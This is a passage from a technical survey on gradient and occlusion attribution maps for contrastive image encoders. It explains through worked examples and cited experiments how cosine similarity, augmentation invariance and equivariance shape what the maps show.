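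The division by $\|z\|$ also affects attribution, because shorter embeddings give larger gradients when all else is equal. Draganov and colleagues trained SimCLR and SimSiam on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that images from another collection, CIFAR-100, had shorter embeddings. An image unlike the training data therefore has a larger gradient, all else being equal, so comparing the raw strength of two maps can confuse how well a pair matches with how closely the image resembles the training data.

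In work on attribution maps, Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues (2021), in *GAM*, come closest to the result. They consider networks whose features are never negative, and write the gradient of the cosine similarity with respect to the feature vector $f_x$ as

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial f_x} = \frac{f_y}{\|f_x\|\,\|f_y\|} - s\,\frac{f_x}{\|f_x\|^2}$$

Both terms are non-negative, so their difference can be negative for features that both images contain. They used this to explain why Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong regions for pairs of dogs and pairs of chairs. The negative gradients were strong on the objects and weakened them in the map relative to the background. The dot product has no second term, so the gradient in their setting can't be negative. They judged these maps by eye. Their network was a DenseNet201 pretrained on ImageNet, with its classifier removed, so the effect doesn't require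 contrastive training.

*Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024) reports a similar problem, in which gradients of a cosine score fluctuate sharply and may vanish as they pass back through the network, producing noisy maps. The factor $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ is also usually small for two photographs of the same face, so some of the vanishing may occur before the gradient enters the network.

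The shrinkage alone doesn't change a map's ranking of pixels, so multiplying every score by 0.14 leaves an insertion or deletion result unchanged. If a program stretches each map to a fixed range before display, as GAM does, the difference in scale disappears and a viewer can't tell a strong gradient from a faint remainder. The change of direction does more damage, as a very small example shows.

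### A two-pixel example

Take an "image" of two pixels and an encoder that only rescales it to length 1, $u(x) = x/\|x\|$. The encoder is exactly invariant to brightness. The first image is $x = (3, 1)$ and the second is $y = (1, 1)$. Their similarity is

$$s = \frac{3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.894$$

The gradient for the first image is

$$\nabla_x s = \frac{1}{\|x\|}\left(\frac{y}{\|y\|} - s\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right) = (-0.045,\ 0.134)$$

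and multiplying by the pixel values gives $(-0.134, 0.134)$, which sums to zero as it should. Pixel 1 is the brightest in the image and supplies three quarters of the product in the numerator, yet its score is negative.

The negative score is correct. Relative to pixel 2, pixel 1 is already too bright to match the second image, so brightening it further makes the match worse. Raising pixel 1 from 3 to 3.1 lowers the similarity from 0.8944 to 0.8900, about as much as the gradient predicts.

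Other ways of scoring the same two pixels give different answers.

| Quantity for the first image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: change in score per unit of added brightness | −0.045 | 0.134 |
| Input × Gradient: change in score per relative change in brightness | −0.134 | 0.134 |
| Occlusion: drop in score when the pixel becomes black | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| Product split: the pixel's share of the numerator, divided by both lengths | 0.671 | 0.224 |

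Only the product split adds up to the similarity of 0.894. Zhu, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*, divide a cosine similarity between image positions in this way, treating the two vector lengths as constants. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, split a dot product over pairs of input features, one from each image. For the two-pixel encoder, only the pairs of corresponding pixels remain. The product split best matches the everyday meaning of "shared evidence", but it ignores each pixel's effect on the length of the vector. It therefore ranks pixel 1 far above pixel 2, although blackening either lowers the score by the same amount.

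The map for the second image is $(0.224, -0.224)$, which has the opposite signs to the first. Increasing pixel 2 in the first image or pixel 1 in the second would make the images more alike. Both gradients are correct, but someone who expects the maps to highlight corresponding regions would take the difference for a failure.

Discarding negative values doesn't help here. GAM keeps only positive gradients and multiplies them by positive activations. If the two pixels were feature activations, GAM would give 0 and 0.134, so only the smaller contributor to the product would remain. This example shows only that discarding negative values isn't guaranteed to help. Features in a real network overlap in ways that two pixels don't, and Barkan and colleagues found that GAM covered the objects in their photographs better than Grad-CAM did.

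The direction of the gradient becomes unstable as the match improves. With the first image still at $(3, 1)$, partners at $(3, 0.9)$ and $(3, 1.1)$ both give similarities above 0.999. The Input × Gradient scores are $(0.009, -0.009)$ for the first partner and $(-0.009, 0.009)$ for the second. After stretching for display, these would be two strong maps with opposite signs, even though the partners are almost the same picture.

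When an image is compared with its own original representation, the similarity is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero. This matters for methods that explain this similarity, such as RELAX, which *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) discusses. For example, the gradient is zero when $(3, 1)$ is compared with itself, but removing pixel 1 lowers the similarity by 0.684 and removing pixel 2 lowers it by 0.051. Such a target can therefore work with methods that change the image by a finite amount, but not with a plain gradient at the original image.

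Integrated Gradients also takes gradients at images other than the original, but with a black baseline it fails in this example. Every image on the line from black to $(3, 1)$ is a darker copy of the same picture, so the similarity stays at 0.894 until the black image, where the encoder's output is undefined. The gradients grow as the copies get darker. With 20 equal steps the scores are −0.48 and 0.48, with 300 steps they are −0.84 and 0.84, and their magnitudes keep growing as steps are added. A trained network is not exactly invariant to brightness all the way down to black, so its scores should converge, but if it is strongly invariant, most of the change in similarity happens at the dark end of the line. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, had the same problem with sentence encoders. Their baseline had to map to the zero vector, which can't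 be rescaled to length 1, so they replaced the cosine similarity with a dot product and retrained the models.

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) calls Integrated Gradients inapplicable to models like CLIP, because a similarity score arises from interactions between features of the two inputs. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) makes the weaker claim that scores for single features give limited insight, and it assigns scores to pairs of features instead. Lin and colleagues, however, apply Integrated Gradients to the cosine similarity without modification, pointing out that it is a single differentiable number.

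The two positions are compatible. With the second image fixed, the numerator $3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1$ is a weighted sum of the first image's pixels, so single-pixel scores are meaningful for that second image. The argument from interactions is that these scores don't show which part of the second image each pixel matched. It doesn't address a separate problem, which is that the gradient measures what would improve the match. A method that scored pairs of pixels by differentiating the cosine could have the same problem.

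### Redundant parts

Random cropping adds an effect that doesn't follow from the cosine formula alone. The loss rewards similar outputs for crops that show different parts of the same dog. A network that learns to produce them can recognise the dog from any of several parts, so removing one part may hardly change its output.

Suppose an encoder adds up feature vectors from four regions of a photograph. Three regions show parts of a dog, and each gives the vector $(1, 0)$. The fourth shows grass and gives $(0, 1)$. The total is $(3, 1)$, and its cosine similarity to $(1, 0)$, the vector for a picture of a dog without grass, is 0.949.

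| Region | Change in score when hidden | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One dog region | −0.054 | 0.032 |
| All three dog regions | −0.949 | 0.095 |
| Grass | +0.051 | −0.095 |

The drops from hiding each dog region separately total 0.16, but hiding all three together removes the entire score. If the three parts instead gave mutually perpendicular vectors and the partner contained all of them, the similarity would be 0.866, hiding one part would lower it by 0.199, and that part's Input × Gradient score would be 0.072. When the parts share one direction, the drop is about a quarter as large and the gradient score is less than half as large.

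The signed gradient map still separates the dog from the grass, but a map of absolute values loses that separation and makes the grass the brightest region, with three times the score of any part of the dog. The two pictures differ in the grass, so a small change there has the largest effect.

The effect of redundancy on a gradient depends on how the network combines responses from different parts of the image. Some networks use max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each channel. If a dog detector gives 0.9 at the head and 0.8 at the paw, the gradient passes only through the head, so it understates the paw's importance. Occlusion understates both parts, because hiding the head lowers the pooled response by only 0.1 and hiding the paw doesn't change it.

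Single-region occlusion is a mild test for a network trained on small crops. The square that Sammani and colleagues use hides 8% of the image and leaves 92% visible. SimCLR's smallest training crops keep only 8%, so the network is sometimes trained to match views that show far less of the image than the occlusion test does.

Sammani and colleagues illustrate the problem by blacking out a region of one image and leaving the other whole. The area around the hidden region is enough to keep the two images' similarity high. They add that this kind of occlusion often marks the background as highly important, and propose hiding regions in both images at once.

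Their example shows that redundancy occurs, but not that crop training causes it. Photographs are redundant for any recogniser, and in Ericsson and Gouk's measurements MoCo-v2 was hardly more tolerant of strong crops than an ordinary classifier. It is plausible that crop training makes single-region tests less informative, but the size of any extra effect in contrastive models is uncertain.

### Wrong gradients and wrong readings

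Whether invariance distorts an attribution map depends on what the map is supposed to show. A gradient is wrong if its values differ from the actual slopes of the score, as they do by design in Guided Backpropagation, which discards part of the signal at each ReLU unit. In the results on brightness, greyscale and cosine similarity, the gradient gives the local sensitivity correctly, and the mistake is to read it as a list of what two images share.

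Zhu and colleagues come close to this distinction when they contrast gradient-based maps, which show how much the output changes with a small change in the input, with maps of which part contributes most to the similarity. Moeller and colleagues also separate the two, and suggest that multiplying the gradient by the input can approximate importance. This approximation can fail for a cosine similarity. In the two-pixel example, the product is negative for the pixel with the larger share.

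Crabbé and van der Schaar hold that a faithful explanation of an invariant model has to agree with the invariance. The gradient does, in the sense that it has no component along any direction that leaves the score unchanged, so the general complaint that gradients ignore invariance is mistaken. Differentiating a greyscale-invariant score gives a map that assigns no separate credit to colour, without any change to the method.

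Sammani and colleagues average over augmentation strengths because, they argue, different strengths can lead to different interpretations of the same prediction, so a map from a single strength can mislead. In their figures, SmoothGrad at one strength highlights regions that don't correspond between the two images, and they report that averaging makes the irrelevant parts fainter.

This reason fits poorly with exact invariance. The gradient for the first image depends on the second only through its output vector $u(y)$. If the model were exactly invariant, blurring or recolouring the second image would leave $u(y)$ unchanged, so the map for the first image would be the same at every augmentation strength. Differences between the maps therefore show that the model is not fully invariant and give information about how the invariance fails.

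However, approximate invariance easily explains their observation. Two views of one photograph have nearly parallel vectors, and the map depends on the small difference between them. A slightly stronger blur can change the direction of that difference, just as replacing $(3, 0.9)$ with $(3, 1.1)$ reversed the two-pixel map. Each map is correct for its own pair but misleading when read as a statement about the photograph in general, so their warning about single strengths is sound. The evidence from non-corresponding regions is weaker, since correct gradients for two images can point to different places.

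Gradients also have a weakness unrelated to invariance. Eberle and colleagues note that in deep networks, gradients become larger, more variable and less informative with every added layer. Such a gradient may be exact for a change too small to see but useless for predicting the effect of changing a whole patch of the image. Averaging over nearby images addresses this weakness in classifiers as much as in contrastive models, so a smoother map after averaging is not in itself evidence that the method has captured invariance.

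## Whether an explanation should stay fixed or move with the image

Sammani and colleagues assume that an explanation of an invariant model has to respect the invariance. If flipping a photograph of a dog leaves the output unchanged, a map of pixel scores could do this by keeping the high scores at the same coordinates or by moving them with the dog to the other side of the picture. Precise versions of the requirement work well for flips but don't fit several augmentations used in contrastive training.

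### Input invariance

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues proposed that an attribution method should satisfy *input invariance*, meaning that it should mirror the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input. If a transformation doesn't affect the model's output, it shouldn't affect the explanation either.

Suppose a two-pixel image has the score $s = x_1 - x_2$. At $(3, 1)$ the score is 2, the gradient is $(1, -1)$ and Input × Gradient gives $(3, -1)$. Adding 10 to both pixels leaves the score and gradient unchanged but changes Input × Gradient to $(13, -11)$. Both maps add up to 2, but the second suggests two large effects that nearly cancel.

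The arithmetic is correct in both cases. In a linear model, Input × Gradient compares each pixel with a pixel of value zero, and the brighter image is further from zero. The scores ignore the shared brightness only if the baseline shifts with it. With a baseline of $(10, 10)$, the brighter image gets the scores $(3, -1)$ again. A method that fails input invariance may therefore just be using an unsuitable baseline.

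Kindermans and colleagues tested the requirement on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small classifier on pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second one for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. If $m$ is the constant added to the input and $w$ holds the weights leading into a first-layer unit, a new bias for that unit cancels the shift:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top}m$$

The two networks then give the same output for every digit. Neither needs to be invariant to brightness, so the experiment tests whether an attribution map depends on how the image is encoded.

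Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but Input × Gradient did not. Integrated Gradients failed with a baseline of zeros and passed with a black image. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the zero baseline compared the digit with two different pictures. The black baseline also failed when the added constant was itself a picture, such as a chequered pattern. For one digit, Kindermans and colleagues even chose the shift so that the maps showed a hand-drawn cat $\hat{s}$:

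$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f/\partial x} - x$$

Multiplying the shifted input $x + m$ by the gradient gives $\hat{s}$. Even with the shift limited to ±0.3 to keep the digit visible, the cat still appeared in the maps from Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad does not prevent this, because it behaves like whatever method it averages.

They also warn that gradients would fail the requirement for two networks with different weights, even if both networks gave the same predictions on every input. This can be true of Guided Backpropagation, whose result depends on how the network is built as well as on its output, but not of plain gradients, because functions that are equal everywhere have equal derivatives.

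The same problem can arise with contrastive encoders if a program subtracts an average colour from the photograph before passing it to the network. For the same encoder and photograph, multiplying the gradient by the original pixel values gives a different map from multiplying it by the shifted values.

### Explanation invariance and equivariance

Crabbé and van der Schaar state the requirement precisely for a *group* $\mathcal{G}$ of transformations. A group contains the identity (the transformation that changes nothing), an inverse for each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. For example, the identity and a horizontal flip form a group.

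Each transformation acts on the image as a matrix $M$, so invariance of the model means $f(Mx) = f(x)$ for every $M$ in the group. For an explanation $e(x)$ of such a model, there are two possible requirements:

$$\text{invariance: } e(Mx) = e(x), \qquad \text{equivariance: } e(Mx) = M'e(x)$$

Here $M'$ describes how the transformation acts on the explanation. For a pixel map it is the same matrix as $M$.

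Whether an explanation should move with the image depends on the type of explanation. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the example of an electrocardiogram with an abnormal heartbeat. If someone shifts the recording in time, a map of the important moments should shift with it. A list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction, or of the concepts the recording contains, should stay the same because the heartbeat hasn't changed. For images, pixel maps should therefore be equivariant, while lists of examples or concepts should be invariant.

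Two metrics measure how closely an explanation meets these requirements:

$$\mathrm{Inv}_{\mathcal{G}}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{sim}\big(e(Mx),\, e(x)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Equiv}_{\mathcal{G}}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{sim}\big(e(Mx),\, M'e(x)\big)$$

For numerical explanations, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, and for categorical ones, such as whether a concept is present, it is the share of matching entries. A value of 1 means the property holds exactly for that image. When a group is too large to test every transformation, Crabbé and van der Schaar sample 50 at random.

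Suppose a strip of three pixels has the map $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and the flipped strip has the map $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$. The cosine between the two maps is 0.26. The do-nothing transformation always contributes 1, so the invariance score is $(1 + 0.26)/2 = 0.63$, while the equivariance score is 1. If the method had returned $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ for both strips, the two scores would be swapped. A score of 0.63 is poor here, because maps without negative values can't score below 0.5 on a group of two. Neither score depends on the strength of a map, so a map that became ten times stronger after a flip could still score 1.

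Crabbé and van der Schaar restrict their definitions to supervised models, but the definitions also work for a similarity score $s(x, y)$ if the second image, $y$, stays fixed, because the score is then a single number that depends on $x$. If the encoder is invariant to a flip $M$, replacing $x$ with $Mx$ should flip the map for $x$ and leave the map for $y$ unchanged. Gradients meet both conditions. They meet the second because $s(Mx, y)$ and $s(x, y)$ are the same function of $y$, so they have the same derivative with respect to $y$.

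### How gradients transform

Let $s$ be a differentiable score with $s(Mx) = s(x)$ for every image $x$, where $M$ has an inverse. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives $M^{\top}\nabla s(Mx) = \nabla s(x)$, and therefore

$$\nabla s(Mx) = M^{-\top}\nabla s(x)$$

where $M^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. The gradient is equivariant if $M^{-\top} = M$, which is true of every orthogonal matrix. A flip only reorders the pixels, so its matrix is a permutation matrix, and permutation matrices are orthogonal. Rotations by 90° and shifts that wrap around the border also qualify. An exactly flip-invariant encoder therefore has gradient maps that flip with the image, without any special explanation method.

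Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and methods that replace single pixels with a baseline value need stronger conditions. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that these methods are equivariant if $M$ is a permutation matrix and the baseline $\bar{x}$ satisfies $M\bar{x} = \bar{x}$. The second condition gives $Mx - \bar{x} = M(x - \bar{x})$, so the difference from the baseline moves with the image. The gradients along the path move in the same way. Since $M$ only reorders entries, multiplying the difference and the gradients entry by entry gives a map that also moves with the image.

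Other orthogonal matrices do not always commute with elementwise multiplication. Rotating $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ by 45° and then multiplying them gives $(0, 1)$, whereas multiplying first and then rotating gives $(0.71, 0.71)$.

A plain black baseline satisfies the condition for flips because flipping leaves it unchanged, but a baseline that is darker on the left doesn't. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves equivariance for its method under a looser condition: the baseline may change as long as it flips or rotates with the input, as a blurred copy of the input does.

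The same reasoning applies to occlusion with a uniform square. Sammani and colleagues use square positions that are symmetric about the centre of the image, so if the score is exactly flip-invariant, the map flips with the image. If the image shifts by 3 pixels, the map may not shift with it, even if the score is invariant to that shift, because the square moves in steps of 8 pixels.

For the other augmentations used in contrastive training, differentiating the invariance condition gives more varied results.

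| Change that leaves the score exactly the same | Plain gradient | Input × Gradient, summed over colour channels |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | moves with the image | moves with the image |
| Adding a constant to every pixel value | stays fixed | generally changes |
| Multiplying brightness by $c$ | same pattern, divided by $c$ | stays fixed |
| Multiplying saturation by $c$ | luminance part stays fixed, colour part divided by $c$ | stays fixed |
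| Greyscale conversion | stays fixed | stays fixed |
| Blur | the sharp picture has a blurred version of the blurred picture's map | no simple rule |

### Colour changes

Colour jitter doesn't move any pixels, so it seems the attribution map should stay the same. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen expect maps to stay fixed under changes of brightness, hue and saturation, and to move with the image under rotation, translation and scaling.

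For plain gradients, their rule requires more than the model's invariance implies. A saturation change with factor $c$ moves each pixel's colour towards or away from its grey value. The gradient at a pixel has a luminance part, which is a multiple of the weights $(0.299, 0.587, 0.114)$, and a colour part, whose three entries sum to zero. If the score is exactly invariant to saturation, the transformation rule leaves the luminance part unchanged and divides the colour part by $c$.

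Suppose the gradient is $(0.299, 0.587, 0.114)$ at pixel A and $(0.2, -0.2, 0)$ at pixel B. A map of each pixel's largest absolute derivative shows 0.587 at A and 0.2 at B. SimCLR's default jitter can reduce saturation to a fifth of its original level, which turns B's gradient into $(1, -1, 0)$. B now ranks above A, although the score hasn't changed. Both maps are correct, because a gradient measures the effect of one unit of pixel value, and one unit is a much larger relative change of colour in a washed-out picture.

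Input × Gradient does stay fixed if one adds up the three channels at each pixel. Let $x_p$ be the colour of pixel $p$, $g_p$ the gradient there, and $C$ an invertible matrix that changes the colour of every pixel in the same way. Then

$$(Cx_p)^{\top}(C^{-\top}g_p) = x_p^{\top}g_p$$

The result holds for brightness and saturation, but not if the jitter adds a constant or cuts off values at white.

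The two metrics don't cover greyscale conversion because it has no inverse. A greyscale-invariant score depends only on luminance, so its gradient is still the same for a photograph and its grey copy. The reversible change of saturation doesn't guarantee equal gradients.

### Blur and crops

If a score $s$ is exactly invariant to a symmetric blur with matrix $B$, then $\nabla s(x) = B\,\nabla s(Bx)$. The sharp photograph's map is therefore a blurred version of the blurred photograph's map, which fits neither the rule that maps stay fixed nor the rule that they move with the image. A useful model can't satisfy this equation for every image, because repeated blurring could reduce a picture to little more than its average colour without changing its score. For ordinary photographs and moderate blur, the equation can hold only approximately.

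Crops remove pixels, so only part of the map has a counterpart in the original image. Researchers usually compare the part that remains. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, do this for pixels that leave the frame during a shift or rotation. Their *self-consistency score* for a transformation $T$ is the average of

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(m \odot T(e(x)),\; m \odot e(T(x))\big)$$

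over images and random transformations, where the mask $m$ is 0 in the area that $T$ fills with padding and 1 elsewhere. Tětková and Hansen also compare only the parts that both images contain.

Masking makes the comparison possible, but the remaining scores don't have to agree. In the earlier example, the encoder adds up vectors from three dog regions and one region of grass, and hiding one dog region lowers the similarity by 0.054. If the photograph is cropped to that dog region and the grass, hiding the dog region lowers the similarity by 0.707, because the crop contains no other part of the dog. A faithful occlusion map should show this thirteenfold increase in the region's importance.

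The crop also reduces the similarity from 0.949 to 0.707, so this encoder isn't invariant to it. An exactly invariant encoder couldn't use anything the crop removes, so its gradient for the full photograph would be zero outside the crop.

### When colour matters to the task

Tětková and Hansen apply their rule only to transformations that leave the correct label unchanged. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead base the condition on the model's output. The two conditions usually agree for everyday photographs, since a photo of a dog still shows a dog when the lighting changes.

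The label condition and the model condition can disagree for a medical image. Suppose a contrastive encoder compares photographs of skin lesions, and a change from brown to red would alter the diagnosis. The label condition doesn't apply to this change. But if training with strong colour jitter has made the encoder invariant to it, the similarity score is the same for both versions, and the model condition still requires the explanation to reflect that invariance. A map that showed the new colour as medical evidence would misrepresent the encoder. If the encoder does respond to the change, a faithful map may change too, even though the encoder's designers intended it to ignore colour.

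The model condition is the right one for faithfulness, but meeting it doesn't make the encoder safe to use. A doctor who sees the lesion highlighted in both versions could easily be reassured and assume that the colour contributed to the score. Checking this requires recolouring the photograph and comparing the two scores.

### When a stable map hides an unstable model

Stability is easy to achieve with a useless explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure instability by the largest relative change of an explanation near an image:

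$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x'\text{ near }x} \frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Smaller values mean greater stability, so an explanation that never changes gets a perfect value of zero. Both *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) and *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) point out this weakness of stability measures. Equivariance has a similar weakness, because an edge detector's output flips with the image but contains no information about the model. Guided Backpropagation comes close to being an edge detector in practice. Tětková and Hansen found it to be one of the most stable methods, but it did poorly on their test of faithfulness.

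A stable explanation is misleading if the model isn't invariant. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, consider a classifier that predicts the same class before and after a flip but relies on the object in one case and the background in the other. A faithful map should show this difference. They also criticise training methods that make Grad-CAM maps agree across transformations, because the classifier can remain sensitive to a transformation even when the maps agree.

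*ExSum* (2022) gives a simple case, a decision tree whose first split is at a feature value of 3. Two inputs with values 2.99 and 3.01 are almost identical, but they go down different branches, which can use entirely different features, so the correct explanations can differ too. For the same reason, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) separates the sensitivity of a model from the sensitivity of its explanation. If a model is too sensitive, a faithful explanation will be unstable.

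Crabbé and van der Schaar limit their requirement, which answers much of this objection. They advise making an explanation invariant only if the model is invariant, and their metrics form one part of an evaluation. A constant map or an edge detector can pass the equivariance test and still fail a deletion test.

The answer is weaker for contrastive encoders, which are only approximately invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar expect a faithful explanation of an approximately invariant model to keep a high score, but they also warn against assuming that the two kinds of invariance decline together. For gradients, the warning is easy to justify. Suppose a flip changes the score by a small amount $\varepsilon(x)$, so that $s(Mx) = s(x) + \varepsilon(x)$. Differentiating gives

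$$\nabla s(Mx) = M\big(\nabla s(x) + \nabla\varepsilon(x)\big)$$

A small $\varepsilon$ can have a large gradient. If $\varepsilon(x) = 0.01\sin(500x_1)$, the flip never changes the score by more than 0.01, but the derivative of $\varepsilon$ with respect to the first pixel reaches 5. The two maps can then look very different even though the scores are nearly equal.

In the equation, the gap between the two maps comes entirely from $\nabla\varepsilon$, which is a property of the model. A low equivariance score for a plain gradient therefore means that the model's local slopes are not symmetric and that the gradient represents them correctly. For other methods, a low score could come from the model or the method, and the metric can't separate the two.

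The results of *HiLRP* (2026), an attribution method for Vision Transformers, need the same care. The paper shifted images by whole processing windows of the network, and the output drifted by 0.07. The rank correlation between the original and shifted maps was about 0.90 for HiLRP and between 0.41 and 0.61 for a gradient map. The gradient map may reflect real differences in slope, so the higher correlation doesn't show that HiLRP is more faithful. HiLRP's consistency also fell as the output drifted further, which is better evidence of faithfulness because a map that only copied the image would have stayed consistent.

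How much instability a map should show depends on its use. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found two almost identical photographs of a dog that had very different gradient maps, even though a classifier assigned them probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307. Someone debugging the classifier may want to see this difference, including any response to background noise, but someone who wants to know which features it uses consistently may prefer a map that leaves such details out. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that, for the second use, the explanation may need to be more stable than the model.

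This choice also affects methods that average maps over transformations to enforce invariance, and methods that filter maps. *DAVE* (2026), for example, removes the parts of a map that don't move consistently with small spatial changes. If the output depends on those parts, removing them makes the map describe the model's typical behaviour more accurately but its behaviour on a particular image less accurately.

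### Models trained for equivariant explanations

One can train the model so that its explanations move with the image, instead of adjusting them afterwards. Wang and Wang built such a classifier, SITE. A feature extractor turns the image into a vector $z$, and a second network uses $z$ to generate a prototype $w_i$ for each class. The score of class $i$ is the inner product $w_i^{\top}z$, and the explanation is the entry-by-entry product $w_i \odot z$, whose entries sum to the class score.

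SITE's training procedure randomly transforms each image, generates the prototypes, and applies the inverse transformation to them. An additional loss penalizes differences between the result and the features of untransformed images from the same class. On CIFAR-10, SITE and an ordinary ResNet-18 both reached about 89% accuracy on transformed images, so the constraint reduced accuracy little, if at all, in this test.

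The explanation is exact only for the features, and to show it on a photograph, Wang and Wang enlarge it to the size of the image, which they call a rough approximation. They considered only rotations and translations, and left scaling and distortion to later work. SITE also needs class labels and a new round of training, so it can't explain an already trained contrastive encoder.

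## Measured effects of augmentation training on attribution maps

A network can give nearly the same score to an image and a shifted copy of it, yet have very different gradients for the two. Experiments can test how often this happens in trained networks, and whether stronger augmentation makes attribution maps worse. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, and few experiments vary only the augmentation.

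### Stable predictions with unstable gradients

Crabbé and van der Schaar began with classifiers that are exactly invariant by design, including one that classifies small pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. They shifted the pictures so that pixels leaving at one edge re-entered at the opposite edge. The predicted probabilities stayed exactly the same, so the attribution maps should have moved with the clothes.

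The maps from two methods, Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation, often did not shift with the image. For one T-shirt, Gradient SHAP gave a clearly different map after the image was shifted, although the model's predicted probability was identical. Both methods compare the image with random baselines, and a random baseline doesn't stay the same when shifted. The model was perfectly invariant, so this failure comes from the methods, and it may be easy to reduce. If every baseline pixel is drawn independently from the same distribution, averaging over more baselines should bring the maps closer to equivariance.

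They then tested classifiers that are only approximately invariant. The clothing classifier's pooling layer had made it ignore position, so they replaced that layer with one that keeps position and trained the new network on randomly shifted pictures. Its predictions became almost invariant to shifts, but the equivariance of its attribution maps dropped substantially. Similarly, two larger networks whose design favours invariance to rotations and reflections without guaranteeing it kept almost invariant predictions during training, while their gradients lost the symmetry.

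These results confirm that augmentation can make predictions nearly invariant without making gradients nearly equivariant. They don't show that augmentation damaged the maps, because the comparison is with networks that have the symmetry built in. The asymmetric gradients are also the true slopes of the networks trained with augmentation.

Crabbé and van der Schaar studied only supervised models. The mechanism also applies to contrastive encoders, because the similarity score is differentiable too, but the size of the effect does not carry over. Their experiments tested class outputs under shifts and rotations, whereas contrastive training relies on crops and colour changes. Gradients of the similarity score also shrink and become unstable for closely matched pairs.

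### Stability under common augmentations

Tětková and Hansen measured how much ordinary changes to a photograph alter its attribution map. They trained three kinds of convolutional network as ImageNet classifiers and chose 500 test photographs at random. They changed the brightness, hue or saturation of each photograph in small steps, or rotated, scaled or shifted it. At every step they recorded the probability of the correct class and the correlation between the new and original maps. For geometric changes, they applied the same change to the original map before computing the correlation.

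Their stability score is the area under the correlation curve divided by the area under the probability curve, with both curves adjusted to start at 1. If the correlation averages 0.45 over the tested range and the adjusted probability averages 0.90, the score is 0.50. A score of 1 means the maps were as stable as the predictions. They chose ranges wide enough to lower the average probability by at least 10% at one end.

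The scores below are for a ResNet-50 on the 391 photographs it classified correctly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer by fixed rules. The table gives scores for the most stable of the three LRP variants tested.

| Method | Brightness | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Scaling | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
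| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| LRP | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Gradient maps changed far more than predictions did, especially after geometric transformations. Part of that difference may come from comparing the maps pixel by pixel. Gradient maps consist largely of fine specks, and rotating or scaling an image requires interpolating between pixels, so two maps could highlight the same regions and still correlate poorly.

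The gradient and Input × Gradient score almost the same in every column except brightness. The brightness test approximately adds a constant to every pixel value, which can change Input × Gradient even when the gradient stays fixed.

All three LRP variants also did well on a deletion test, so their stability is better evidence of a useful map than Guided Backpropagation's.

Tětková and Hansen trained one ResNet-50 with random crops, flips and erased patches, and another with TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen change to each picture, such as a rotation or a change of brightness. The two networks had almost the same stability scores under brightness changes. Tětková and Hansen concluded that training with augmentation doesn't make explanations more stable.

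Their result doesn't suggest that more varied augmentation made the maps worse either. The comparison keeps the architecture and the type of training fixed, but it is a weak test of invariance training in general because even the network with limited augmentation was trained on crops and flips. The score is also a ratio, so it would not change if additional augmentation improved both the correlation area and the probability area by a tenth.

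Comparing single networks is also risky. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) finds that both gradient maps and Integrated Gradients maps differ clearly between networks whose training differed only in the random seed. For similar reasons, *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) criticises an earlier study of augmentation for training only one model per augmentation.

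### Supervised contrastive training

*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using five networks trained with each of three losses. It compares cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with two losses that pull pictures of the same class together. The supervised contrastive loss has the same form as SimCLR's but treats all pictures of a class in the batch as positives. The triplet loss compares each picture with one picture from its own class and one from another class.

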